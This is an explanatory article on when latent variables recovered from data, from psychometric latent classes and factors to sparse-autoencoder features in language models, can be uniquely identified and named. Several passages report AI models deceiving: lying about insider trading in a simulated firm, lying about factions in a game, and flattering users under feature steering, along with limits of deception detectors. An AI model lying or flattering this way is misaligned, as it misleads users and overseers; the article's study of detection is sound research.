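# When latent states recovered from neural networks correspond to human concepts

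## What are latent states, and what would it mean for one to match a human concept?

A latent variable is a quantity that researchers cannot observe directly but infer from things they can observe. For example, psychologists infer intelligence, anxiety and political outlook from people's answers to tests and questionnaires. Specialists in psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, have spent decades working out when such inferences are valid.

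Interpretability researchers now do something similar with neural networks. They try to explain a network's behaviour by what happens inside it, and one of their methods is to extract hidden variables from its internal activity and name them. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reported variables for deception, sycophancy and power-seeking inside Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) reported internal representations of emotion concepts in the later Claude Sonnet 4.5.

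The names matter because people would like to act on them. A developer with a trustworthy "deception" reading could tell when a model was lying. The reading's trustworthiness depends on how well the hidden variable corresponds to the concept it is named after, a problem psychometricians have long faced with their own hidden variables.

### Latent classes and local independence

Paul Lazarsfeld and Neil Henry gave a small example in *Latent Structure Analysis* (1968). In a survey of 1,000 people, 500 read journal A and 400 read journal B. If the two habits were unrelated, half of B's readers, or 200 people, should also read A, but 260 do. Of the people who read A, 52% also read B, compared with 28% of those who don't read A.

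Now split the same people by education.

| | Both journals | Only A | Only B | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 260 | 240 | 140 | 360 | 1,000 |
| High education | 240 | 160 | 60 | 40 | 500 |
| Low education | 20 | 80 | 80 | 320 | 500 |

In the high-education group, 60% of A's readers read B, and so do 60% of those who don't read A. In the low-education group, both figures are 20%. Within each group, the association disappears. Educated people in this example read more of both journals, so combining the two groups made the journals look connected.

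Psychometricians call this local independence: once the latent variable is held fixed, the observed answers are statistically independent of one another. They use it in reverse. Suppose nobody had recorded education, so that only the top row of the table existed. A researcher could still propose that the population consists of hidden groups, called latent classes, within which the answers are independent. If $\pi_c$ is the share of people in class $c$, the probability of a whole set of answers $x_1,\dots,x_n$ is

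$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_{c}\pi_c\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid c).$$

The product expresses local independence algebraically. For example, suppose there are two classes of equal size. In the first, people read A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.6. In the second, both probabilities are 0.2. The chance that someone reads both is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.26, which corresponds to the 260 people in the table.

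The model also gives the probability that a person belongs to each class, given which journals they read. Someone who reads both journals has a probability of 0.24/0.26, or about 92%, of belonging to the first class. For someone who reads only B, the probability is 43%. These probabilities describe the researcher's uncertainty, because the model assumes that each person belongs to exactly one class.

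Nothing in the calculation produces the word "education". The output is a set of proportions, and the researcher looks at them and picks a name. In a tutorial on the method, UCLA's *latent class analysis*, the example is drinking among adults, with three supposed types: abstainers, social drinkers and alcoholics. Those names come from the analyst, who thinks the answers look like what such people would say. With the journals, "wealthy" or "lives in a city" might have seemed just as apt as "educated" to someone who saw only the two classes. (Whether the answers even single out one set of classes is a separate question, about uniqueness.)

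Latent variables can be continuous instead of classes. The Rasch model, which is common in educational testing, places each person on a continuous scale, such as ability. Andrich points out in *Local Independence and Latent Class Analysis* that local independence then holds at the level of the person instead of the coarser level of the group. Continuous variables like these are closer than classes to what researchers find in networks.

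### Activations, and three ways of working with them

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, every token has a vector $h$ of $d$ numbers, called its activations. Later layers use this vector and add to it, and the model predicts the next token from the final result.

In the psychometric sense, activations are observed variables, though people in machine learning often call them hidden states. A researcher with access to the model can record every activation exactly, so activations correspond to the answers on a questionnaire. The latent part is whatever structure underlies them.

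That structure is hard to see because single entries rarely mean anything on their own. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A popular explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in the $d$-dimensional space and letting the directions overlap slightly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still classes this as a hypothesis for large language models. Most current tools nevertheless look for directions.

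The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from the activations. A researcher collects texts with known labels, say biographies of surgeons and of nurses, runs them through the model, records the activations and fits a set of weights that separates the two groups. The result is a weighted sum. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, writes it as

$$s(h)=w^{\top}z(h)+b,$$

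where $z(h)$ is the activation vector after rescaling, $w$ holds the weights and $b$ is a constant. A high score means "surgeon", a low one "nurse". One easy way of getting the weights is to subtract the average activation for nurses from the average for surgeons, and to use the difference as the direction.

A probe needs someone to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a small second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, drawn from a large set that it learns at the same time. The set is the dictionary, and each direction in it is a feature. The encoder works out how strongly each feature $i$ is present:

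$$f_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot h+b_i).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or on to some positive degree. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations by adding up the directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant vector $b_0$:

$$\hat h=b_0+\sum_{i}f_i\,d_i.$$

Training adjusts all of these quantities to make the following loss small on average:

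$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i.$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term charges for every bit of feature strength, which pushes most features to exactly zero, and $\lambda$ sets the price. (The directions have to have length one, or the SAE could dodge the charge by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.)

To see what the penalty does, suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Three times the first direction plus four times the second reconstructs the activation exactly, with a penalty of 7λ. Five times the third direction does too, with a penalty of 5λ. Since both reconstructions are exact, only the penalty makes training favour the solution with one active feature.

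The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on a given token. Reconstructions from their dictionaries accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% could lie outside what the dictionaries capture.

SAE features come without names, so researchers label each one by looking at the texts on which it is most strongly active. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet was most active on fictional flattery, including a toast to the Emperor Nero and the line "You are a generous and gracious man", and Templeton and colleagues labelled it "sycophantic praise".

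Probes and SAEs only read the activations. Steering changes them. The researcher picks a direction $v$, which may be a probe's weights or an SAE feature, and adds some multiple of it while the model is running:

$$\tilde h=h+\alpha v.$$

Templeton and colleagues used a variant, holding a feature at a chosen strength. They told Claude that the user had invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". Claude normally replied that the saying was old. When they held the sycophantic-praise feature at five times its highest observed value, Claude called the user "an unmatched genius".

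### How far the parallel goes

| Psychometrics | Interpretability |
|---|---|
| A person | A token in its context |
| Answers to questionnaire items | Activations |
| A latent class or trait | An SAE feature |
| Naming a class from its typical answers | Labelling a feature from the texts that activate it |

The correspondence is good enough that results from one column bear on the other, but it is loose in several places.

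The most obvious difference between latent classes and SAE features is that a case belongs to one class, whereas many features are active at once, each with its own strength. When Templeton and colleagues showed the model a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge and discarded features that also responded to a picture of Taylor Swift, the top remaining features included one for the bridge, two for places and phone numbers in San Francisco, and one for landmarks and nature trails. These features can all be active for the same picture, but a latent class model would have to assign it to a single class.

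The factor model is a closer relative. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives its basic form as

$$x=Lf+e,$$

where $x$ holds the observed scores, $f$ the strengths of several constructs (the attributes the scores are meant to measure), $L$ the weight of each construct in each score, and $e$ the error. An SAE's decoder has the same shape: observed numbers on one side, and on the other a weighted sum of graded hidden variables plus whatever the reconstruction misses. But factor analysts assume fewer constructs than observed scores, and use them to summarise. An SAE normally has far more features than there are activations to explain, and it relies on the sparsity penalty to choose among the many sums that would fit.

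An SAE is also fitted differently from a latent class model. The latent class model requires the observed answers to be independent of each other within each class, whereas the SAE is trained only to reconstruct its input accurately from few parts.

A questionnaire item such as "Do you read journal A?" has a meaning before anyone fits a model, and an analyst can use that meaning to name a class. The 812th entry of an activation vector has no such meaning, so all the evidence for a feature's label has to come from outside the fitted model, either from the texts that activate the feature or from what happens when someone changes it. Probes still need this kind of evidence. A probe gets its name from its training labels, but its fitted score may not measure the concept it is named after.

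### What the label "deception" can mean

A researcher who labels a feature "deception" may mean that it responds to text about deception, that it is active when the model itself deceives, or that the model uses it to deceive, so that the lie depends on it. People easily conflate these claims, partly because "feature" has more than one meaning. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in the activations that both predicts a concept and causally matters to it, so a direction has to pass tests before it counts as a feature. In everyday SAE work, researchers call every direction in the dictionary a feature as soon as training ends.

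The claim that a latent state responds to text about deception is the weakest of the three. A model has read many novels, court reports and articles on fraud, so we should expect something inside it to track the subject. Templeton and colleagues make this point, and warn that knowing about lies differs from being able to lie and from actually lying. They also note that a feature for harmful AI might activate just because the model is explaining that it was trained to be harmless.

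To check whether the feature is active when the model itself deceives, somebody first has to define which outputs count as deception. The coding rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) exclude outputs in which a model quotes, explains or rejects a deceptive plan, or makes an honest mistake. All of these could contain plenty of text about deception. Other cases are harder to classify. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) discusses a simulated trading firm in which a model can trade on an insider tip, against company policy, and then lie about it to its boss. The model may take the scenario as real, or it may take itself to be playing a dishonest trader, with no actual person misled. A feature that is active during the lie would be evidence of deception on the first reading and of acting on the second, and the activations by themselves don't show which reading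 is correct.

To say that the model uses the feature is to make a causal claim. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent something: the state carries information about the thing, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets and also about what ink the printer had in stock. A person finding their way across town uses only the information about the streets. Similarly, a feature's activation could rise every time a model lied even if nothing later in the network used it.

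If a model uses a feature to deceive, the feature must be active during at least some of its deceptions. But a feature can be active during a deception without the model using it to deceive. A feature's response to stories about liars doesn't establish that it is active when the model itself deceives, or that the model uses it to do so. Similarly, if a model flatters users when its praise feature is set to five times its maximum, this shows that the feature's direction can produce flattery, but not that Claude relies on that direction when it flatters a user unprompted.

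A feature labelled with a human concept may not track or control the behaviour that the concept describes. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), 38 language models played a game that rewarded lying about which faction they belonged to, and all of them lied. For the Gemma and Llama models, some SAE features had been automatically labelled as deception. Those features were seldom active during the lies, and turning them up or down did not stop the lying. Since the labels were automatic, the models may well have internal states for lying that were labelled as something else or not labelled at all.

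## When do observations determine the latent classes behind them?

A name for a latent class is only useful if there is one definite class to name. If two different sets of classes would produce each pattern of answers to a questionnaire with the same probability, no amount of data could show which set a researcher had found, and there would be little point in arguing over whether to call one of the classes "educated" or "wealthy". Statisticians call this a question of identifiability. They ask whether the model's parameters can be determined from the exact probability of every pattern of answers, which an infinitely large sample would provide.

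### Strict and generic identifiability

With yes/no questions, the latent class formula needs only one rate for each class and item, the probability $p_{ci}$ that a member of class $c$ answers yes to item $i$. Writing 1 for yes and 0 for no, it becomes

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_{c=1}^{r}\pi_c\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_{ci}^{\,x_i}(1-p_{ci})^{1-x_i}.$$

Since the class shares $\pi_c$ add up to one, a model with $r$ classes and $n$ items has $r-1$ free shares and $rn$ rates to recover.

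Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables*, call a model strictly identifiable if two different sets of parameter values never give the same distribution of answers. Taken literally, this definition excludes every latent class model with more than one class, because renumbering the classes, known as label swapping, changes the parameter values but not the distribution. Three classes can be numbered in six ways, and $r$ classes in $r!$ ways. Label swapping does little harm when a researcher wants the single best-fitting solution, so statisticians usually call a model identifiable if only the numbering is undetermined.

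Label swapping matters more when the classes have opposite meanings. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), a language model judges each case several times, and a two-class model uses the verdicts to estimate how many cases are positive and how often the judge errs. Suppose 30% of cases are positive, and the judge accepts 80% of the positives and 10% of the negatives. The verdicts would look exactly the same if 70% of cases were positive and the judge accepted 10% of the positives and 80% of the negatives. The remedy is to require the false positive and false negative rates to sum to less than one, which assumes that the judge does better than chance. That assumption is reasonable for a competent judge, but the verdicts alone can't confirm it.

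Generic identifiability is a weaker standard. A model is generically identifiable if its parameters are unique for all values except a set of measure zero, which takes up no volume in the space of possible values, as a line takes up no area in a plane. Uniqueness fails, for example, when two classes answer every item at identical rates. Moving people between the classes then doesn't change the distribution of answers, so we can recover only their combined share. But if the true parameter values were drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the probability of two classes having exactly equal rates would be zero.

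### Why two journals can't settle the classes

Identifiability fails completely in the journal survey. The two equal classes, with reading rates of 0.8 and 0.2 for A and 0.6 and 0.2 for B, fit the survey exactly, but so do other classes.

The survey's figures could also come from a class with 20% of the people and another with 80%. Suppose the rates in the first class are 0.9 for A and 1.0 for B, and the rates in the second are 0.4 for A and 0.25 for B. The share of people who read A is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5. The share who read B is 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, and the share who read both is 0.2 × 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.26. These three shares determine the rest of the table, so the whole table matches the survey's.

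The two solutions disagree about who belongs where. The table gives the probability that a person is in the class that reads more.

| Reads | People | Equal classes | Classes of 20% and 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both journals | 260 | 92% | 69% |
| Only A | 240 | 67% | 0% |
| Only B | 140 | 43% | 14% |
| Neither | 360 | 11% | 0% |

Someone who reads only A probably belongs to the heavier-reading class in one solution and cannot belong to it in the other. A larger survey would give more precise figures for the four cells, but both solutions would still fit them.

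There are many more solutions besides these two. Let $\pi$ be the share of one class, and let $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ be the differences between the classes' reading rates. The covariance of the two habits, which is how far joint readership exceeds what independence would give, is then

$$0.26-0.5\times0.4=0.06=\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta_A\,\Delta_B.$$

The equal classes give 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.06, and the unequal classes give 0.16 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.06. The model has five parameters, but a table of four cells that sum to one supplies only three independent numbers. A researcher can therefore choose $\pi$ and $\Delta_A$ more or less freely, solve for $\Delta_B$, and then set the rates to match the overall readership, as long as every rate stays between 0 and 1.

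As Allman and colleagues note, the mathematician Joseph Kruskal pointed out that a two-way table from a model with two or more classes never has a unique solution, no matter how many answers each item allows.

Ambiguity of this kind has affected estimates of how many people died in armed conflicts. Researchers compare incomplete lists of victims and use the overlap to estimate how many people appear on none of them. Because some people are more likely than others to be listed, researchers may divide the population into latent classes. *On the Identifiability of Latent Class Models for Multiple-Systems Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, 2020) gives two such models for a pair of lists. In the first, half the population has a 25% chance of appearing on each list and the other half has a 74% chance. In the second, 86% of the population has about a 50% chance and the rest have a 99% chance. Both models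 predict the same pattern among people who appear on at least one list, but the first implies that the lists miss 31.6% of the population, and the second 21.9%. If the lists contained 1,000 different names, the estimated total would be about 1,460 under the first model and about 1,280 under the second.

Aleshin-Guendel proves that a family of models with $J$ classes determines the size of the population only if there are at least $2J$ lists. A popular program allows five classes by default, which would require ten lists, more than human rights researchers usually have. Aleshin-Guendel could find the number of classes for only two of the published applications, one of them on drug-related killings in the Philippines. Both presented results from models with too many classes for the number of lists they had.

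### A third variable and Kruskal's theorem

Suppose the survey had also asked about a third journal, C, which the two classes read at different rates. By the covariance formula, C's covariance with A divided by its covariance with B equals $\Delta_A/\Delta_B$. This ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for the equal classes and 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67, for the unequal classes, so the survey data would show which was right.

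A third journal does more than decide between two candidates. Let $T$ be the average of the product of all three deviations from the mean, that is, of (A − 0.5)(B − 0.4)(C − C's overall readership), with each journal coded as 1 or 0. For two classes, some algebra gives

$$\frac{T^2}{\mathrm{cov}(A,B)\,\mathrm{cov}(A,C)\,\mathrm{cov}(B,C)}=\frac{(1-2\pi)^2}{\pi(1-\pi)}.$$

The survey gives everything on the left-hand side, and the right-hand side depends only on the class sizes. It is 0 for equal classes and 2.25 for classes of 20% and 80%. Once $\pi$ is known, the covariances give the differences in reading rates, and the overall readership then gives the rates themselves. The right-hand side is the same for $\pi$ and $1-\pi$, which is label swapping again. The equation also can't be used if the classes read C at the same rate, because two of the covariances are then zero.

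Kruskal's theorem, from 1977, covers three observed variables with any number of classes and possible answers. Each variable has a matrix whose rows give the probabilities of its possible answers in each class. The Kruskal rank of the matrix is the largest number $I$ such that every set of $I$ rows is linearly independent, meaning that no row in the set is a weighted sum of the others. Ordinary rank requires only that at least one set of that size be independent.

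Suppose the probabilities of yes and no to an item are (0.8, 0.2), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7) in three classes. The matrix with these rows has an ordinary rank of 2, because the first and third rows are independent, but a Kruskal rank of only 1, because the first two rows are identical. The item can help to separate the first two classes from the third, but not from each other. If the second row were (0.5, 0.5), every pair of rows would be independent and the Kruskal rank would be 2.

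If the three variables have Kruskal ranks $I_1$, $I_2$ and $I_3$, and every class has some members, the parameters are unique up to label swapping whenever

$$I_1+I_2+I_3\ge 2r+2.$$

Two classes need a sum of at least 6, which three yes/no items reach as long as the classes differ on each item. Three classes need at least 8. Three yes/no items can't reach 8, because a matrix with two columns has a rank of at most 2, but three items with three possible answers each can reach 9. When the sum is too small, the theorem doesn't establish whether the observations determine the classes.

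### How many items are enough?

Questionnaires usually have more than three items. Allman and colleagues extended Kruskal's theorem to them by dividing the items into three groups and treating each group as one variable with many possible answers. Five yes/no items, for example, can form two pairs and a single item. Each pair has four possible combinations of answers, and the single item has two possible answers. With four classes, the Kruskal ranks are generically 4, 4 and 2, which add up to the required 10.

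In general, a model with $r$ classes is generically identifiable if it has at least

$$2\lceil\log_2 r\rceil+1$$

yes/no items, where the brackets mean rounding up. That is 5 items for four classes, 9 for sixteen and only 21 for a thousand. Researchers had used such models for decades, for instance to classify bacteria, although statisticians knew that strict identifiability failed even with label swapping set aside. The result helps to explain why the models had behaved well in practice.

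The generic result is useful only to the extent that real cases avoid the exceptional set. In *On the Identifiability of Finite Mixtures of Finite Product Measures*, Tahmasebi, Motahari and Maddah-Ali (2018) point to population genetics, where many observed variables have exactly the same distribution in every subpopulation. The true parameters then lie inside the exceptional set. For yes/no items, Tahmasebi and colleagues prove that uniqueness is certain if there are at least $2r-1$ items on which every class has a different rate. With one fewer such item, uniqueness fails for some models. For a thousand classes, this guarantee requires 1,999 such items, while the generic result requires only 21 items.

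Counting parameters is not a safe substitute for the theorems, as an example from the statistician Leo Goodman shows. His model has three classes and four yes/no items, which gives 12 rates and 2 free shares, or 14 parameters. Four items have 16 answer patterns, whose probabilities sum to one, so there are 15 free numbers, more than the number of parameters. But the distributions that the model can produce fill only 13 dimensions. For typical parameter values, infinitely many others, forming at least a curve, therefore give exactly the same probabilities.

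The missing dimension comes from constraints on the 16 probabilities. These form a 4 × 4 table, with the answers to items 1 and 2 as rows and the answers to items 3 and 4 as columns. Within a single class, every row is a multiple of every other. The full table is the sum of three such tables, so its rank is at most 3 and its determinant must be zero. The two other ways of pairing the items each give another determinant that must be zero. The third condition follows from the first two, so there are two independent constraints and the dimension is 15 − 2 = 13.

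*Identifiability of Partial-Mastery Cognitive Diagnostic Models* (2026) describes a more mechanical way to find the dimension, which is to compute how each answer probability changes with each parameter, collect these derivatives in a matrix, the Jacobian, and find its rank at a typical point. If the rank is below the number of parameters, the parameters can't be unique. Full rank rules out other solutions close by, but a quite different solution could still exist further away.

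All of these results for latent classes take the number of classes as given. Allman and colleagues call this assumption crucial to their approach and leave the choice of number aside. The journal data themselves would fit three classes as exactly as two, if only because a researcher could split one class into two identical halves. (How to choose the number is a problem of its own.)

### Rotation in factor analysis

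Continuous latent variables bring a different ambiguity. Suppose that the hidden variables $f$ in the factor model, called factors, are independent and normally distributed, all with the same variance. For any rotation matrix $P$,

$$x=Lf+e=(LP)(P^{\top}f)+e,$$

and the rotated factors $P^{\top}f$ are again independent and normal. Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, draw the usual conclusion that infinitely many sets of weights fit the data equally well.

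Suppose one researcher explains test scores using two independent factors, verbal ability $v$ and mathematical ability $m$. A reading test has a weight of 0.8 on $v$, and an algebra test has a weight of 0.8 on $m$. A second researcher could instead use $(v+m)/\sqrt2$, which looks like general ability, and $(v-m)/\sqrt2$, which looks like a leaning towards words over numbers. The reading test then has weights of 0.57 and 0.57 on these factors, and the algebra test has weights of 0.57 and −0.57. Both models predict exactly the same scores, so test results can't show which is right.

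Extra assumptions can remove the ambiguity caused by rotation. One is that each factor has at least two "anchor" variables, which depend on that factor alone. Assuming that the reading test depends on one factor alone, for example, rules out the second researcher's solution. Another is that the factors are independent but not normally distributed. Only some rotations keep such factors independent, whereas normal distributions look the same after rotation. But the analyst needs a reason to believe one of these assumptions. If every school test draws a little on general ability, there are no anchors for separate talents.

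Moran and Aragam describe the same trouble in modern generative models, where networks with quite different internal parameters can produce identical distributions of outputs.

Whether observations determine a latent variable model can also depend on the assumed distribution of the latent variable. Item response models, which include the Rasch model, set the probability of a yes to item $j$ at $f(\beta_j+\alpha_j^{\top}z)$. Here $z$ is the person's position on one or more traits, $\alpha_j$ is how strongly the item depends on them, $\beta_j$ shifts the overall rate, and $f$ is a fixed S-shaped curve. Analysts usually assume that $z$ is normally distributed. Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, found that if the distribution is left free, uniqueness fails for almost every set of parameters, whereas in a latent class model with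 enough items it fails only in exceptional cases. Reshaping the trait distribution can offset a slight change in the item parameters, so that the distribution of answers stays exactly the same. This remains possible even if the mean, the variance and any finite number of further moments are fixed.

Cui and Xu's second result is much more encouraging. Under some regularity conditions, the largest possible gap between two equivalent sets of item parameters shrinks at least as fast as $\exp\{-c(\log n)^2\}$ as the number of items $n$ grows, which is faster than any power of $1/n$. With many items, then, the solutions may differ too little to matter. The proof doesn't give a value for the constant $c$, so we can't use it to work out how many items a given study needs. The number of traits can also be ambiguous, because a model with an extra, weak trait can give exactly the same answers as one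 without it if the distribution of the remaining traits changes to compensate.

### Factor indeterminacy

The weights and rotation of a factor model do not uniquely determine its factors. Psychometricians call this factor indeterminacy. The dispute over it goes back to reviews of Charles Spearman's book on general intelligence, *The Abilities of Man* (1927). Edwin Wilson noticed that more than one variable could serve as Spearman's general factor.

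The cause is a shortage of information. A model with $n$ observed scores and $m$ factors has $n$ errors as well, so there are $n+m$ hidden quantities behind $n$ visible ones. The best an analyst can do is to estimate a factor from the scores. Let $\hat f$ be the best linear estimate and $\rho$ its correlation with the factor, which has a variance of one. Then $\hat f$ has a variance of only $\rho^2$, and something has to supply the rest. Let $s$ be any variable with mean zero and variance one that is unrelated to the scores, such as random noise. Both of the following satisfy every requirement of the model:

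$$f'=\hat f+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,s,\qquad f''=\hat f-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,s.$$

The part that the two versions of the factor share contributes $\rho^2$ to their correlation, and their opposed parts subtract $1-\rho^2$. Their correlation is therefore $2\rho^2-1$, which Louis Guttman showed is the lowest possible correlation between two admissible versions. With $\rho=0.8$, a value many researchers would be pleased with, this minimum is 0.28. When $\rho$ is about 0.71, two versions can be uncorrelated, and below that they can be negatively correlated.

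More items help. Suppose there is one factor, and every item correlates 0.6 with it.

| Items | Correlation of best estimate with factor | Lowest correlation between two versions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Psychometricians have never agreed on how worrying this is. David Bartholomew argued in the 1980s that a factor is a random variable, that the scores leave some uncertainty about it, and that reporting this uncertainty solves the problem. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, agrees that analysts should report it but denies that this is enough, since the best estimate still doesn't have the distribution that the model gives the factor. On either view, anyone who wants to name the factor faces much the same practical problem. With $\rho=0.8$,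 36% of the factor's variance is unrelated to every item, so the items can't show what that part consists of.

Peeters concludes that the weights in a learned representation don't fix a factor's meaning, because the same weights are compatible with versions of the factor that give the same people very different scores. Peeters also concludes that this indeterminacy disappears only as the number of observed variables goes to infinity and each factor influences a steady share of them. The factor model is therefore, in Peeters's view, well suited to data with thousands of variables and possibly unsuited to traditional surveys. Methods that force most weights to zero make factors easier to interpret but less determinate, because each factor then influences fewer variables.

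Peeters also connects the problem to variational autoencoders, networks that learn to generate data from latent variables. In a failure called posterior collapse, the data carry no information about a latent variable. Researchers often blame the training method, but Peeters regards the collapse as an extreme form of factor indeterminacy. Stacking several layers of latent variables should make the problem worse, because each layer normally has fewer variables than the one below and so offers less evidence about the layer above. Peeters bases this on a thought experiment with stacked factor models and does not measure how often it happens in trained models.

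Peeters's theorem assumes far fewer factors than observed variables. A language model has thousands of activations per token, but an SAE's dictionary usually has even more features, so a separate argument is needed to show whether those features are unique.

### A unique answer from the wrong model

Identifiability is a property of an assumed model, so a solution can be unique and fit the data perfectly even if the population contains nothing like the classes it describes.

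Suppose each person has their own probability of reading a journal, the same for A, B and C, and these probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the population. People then range smoothly from those who read nothing to those who read everything, with no distinct groups. A randomly chosen person has a 1/2 chance of reading a given journal, a 1/3 chance of reading both journals in a given pair, and a 1/4 chance of reading all three.

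Two equal classes, with reading rates of about 21% and 79%, give exactly the same figures as the smooth range. Kruskal's condition holds, so a researcher who assumes two classes will find only one solution, which fits perfectly but describes two groups that don't exist. Data on a fourth journal would barely reveal the error. Out of 1,000 people, 200 would read all four journals if the range were smooth, and 194 would if there were two classes with those rates. Adding a third class would make the fit perfect again.

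Peeters takes the pragmatic view that an analyst may treat latent factors as real if the factor model describes how the data arose and the estimated factors work, whether or not anyone can put them into words. That seems fair, but the condition is demanding, since even a perfect fit to three journals doesn't show whether there are two groups or a continuum.

Peeters also insists that naming a factor neither explains it nor shows that it exists. Even when the classes are real and the solution is unique, the analyst has only a list of shares and rates. To find out what the members of a class have in common, the analyst would need information that wasn't in the survey, such as school records, pay slips or addresses.

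## Do a network's activations determine one set of features?

An SAE's dictionary might have 4,096 directions in a space of 768 dimensions, so there are normally infinitely many ways to write an activation vector as a weighted sum of them. Any uniqueness has to come from sparsity, the requirement that only a few features are active at a time.

Sparsity would have to determine both the dictionary and, once the dictionary is fixed, the code for a given activation vector. The code is the list of feature strengths.

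### When a dictionary allows only one code

Suppose that an SAE reconstructs activations exactly, with at most $m$ features active at a time. Leaving out the constant, we can write $h=Df$, where the columns of $D$ are the features' directions and $f$ is the code. The spark of $D$ is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. (It is one more than the Kruskal rank of the same vectors.)

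If the spark is greater than $2m$, no activation vector has two codes. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, give the short proof. Suppose that $f$ and $f'$ both reconstruct $h$, each with at most $m$ active features. Then

$$D(f-f')=h-h=0.$$

The difference $f-f'$ has at most $2m$ nonzero entries. Any nonzero entries would be the weights of a linear dependence among at most $2m$ columns, but no such dependence exists when the spark is above $2m$. So the two codes are the same.

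The three directions in the earlier example were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). No two are parallel, so any two are independent, but three vectors in a plane are always dependent. The spark is therefore 3. With one active feature, the condition holds because 3 is greater than 2. Every activation lies on one of three lines through the origin, and we can tell from the line which feature produced it.

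With two active features, uniqueness would require a spark greater than 4, so it fails here. The activation (4, 4) is 4 times (1, 0) plus 4 times (0, 1). It is also 1 times (1, 0) plus 5 times (0.6, 0.8). The activation does not show which sum the network computed. A sparsity penalty would favour the second code, but only because its strengths add up to less. Many recent SAEs, called TopK SAEs, have no such penalty. They keep a fixed number of the strongest features and set the rest to zero, and both codes satisfy a limit of two.

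The choice of code affects experiments. If a researcher ablates the feature (1, 0), this removes 4 units under the first code and leaves (0, 4), but removes only 1 unit under the second and leaves (3, 4). The network would then continue from different states, even though the dictionary, the original activation and the ablated feature are the same.

In $d$ dimensions any $d+1$ vectors are dependent, so the spark is at most $d+1$, and the guarantee can't cover more than $d/2$ active features. Most SAEs stay well below that. Finding the actual spark of a large dictionary is much harder. Squires and Ravikumar note that the problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient general method. A lower bound is easier to compute: if $\mu$ is the largest absolute cosine between any two features, the spark is at least $1+1/\mu$. But among 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, some pair must have an absolute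 cosine of at least about 0.033, so this bound can't establish the guarantee for more than 15 active features, while SAEs of that size often use 40.

### When the activations determine the dictionary

Even if every activation has only one code in a given dictionary, a different dictionary might fit just as well, depending on how varied the data are.

Suppose at most two features are active at once, in a space of many dimensions. Activations that combine features 1 and 2 fill out a plane, and those that combine features 1 and 3 fill out another. The two planes meet in a line, which is the direction of feature 1. But if feature 1 only ever occurs together with feature 2, all the activations that include it lie in one plane, and many other pairs of directions would account for them.

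Squires and Ravikumar use the same reasoning for any number of active features. If the spark is above $2m$, and every combination of up to $m$ features occurs with freely varying strengths, the dictionary is unique except for the order and scale of its directions. (Doubling a direction and halving its strength leaves the activations unchanged.) They adapt this result from a 2006 theorem about dictionary learning, the older field from which SAEs descend. No real training set could include every combination, since there are about $10^{96}$ ways to choose 40 features from 4,096.

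Their own contribution is a more general theorem, which treats extracting concepts as identifying a generative model. The model consists of a probability distribution over concepts and a mixing rule that turns concepts into activations, possibly with noise. A one-to-one rewriting of the concepts gives a rival model only if the rewritten concepts still have a distribution that the researcher's assumptions allow, and some allowed mixing rule turns them into the same activations. A researcher can find what the data leave undetermined by working out which rewritings meet each condition and keeping those that meet both. The theorem needs some technical conditions, mainly that the mixing rule is a one-to-one function followed by a fixed kind of noise, and that the noise never makes two different distributions look alike.

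Several results are then special cases. In factor analysis, rotations are on both lists unless the researcher also assumes non-normal factors. In dictionary learning, the only linear rewritings that keep every sparse code sparse are reorderings and rescalings. In a mixture model, the concept is a class number, and a one-to-one rewriting can only renumber the classes. A mixture of distinct normal distributions is therefore unique up to label swapping.

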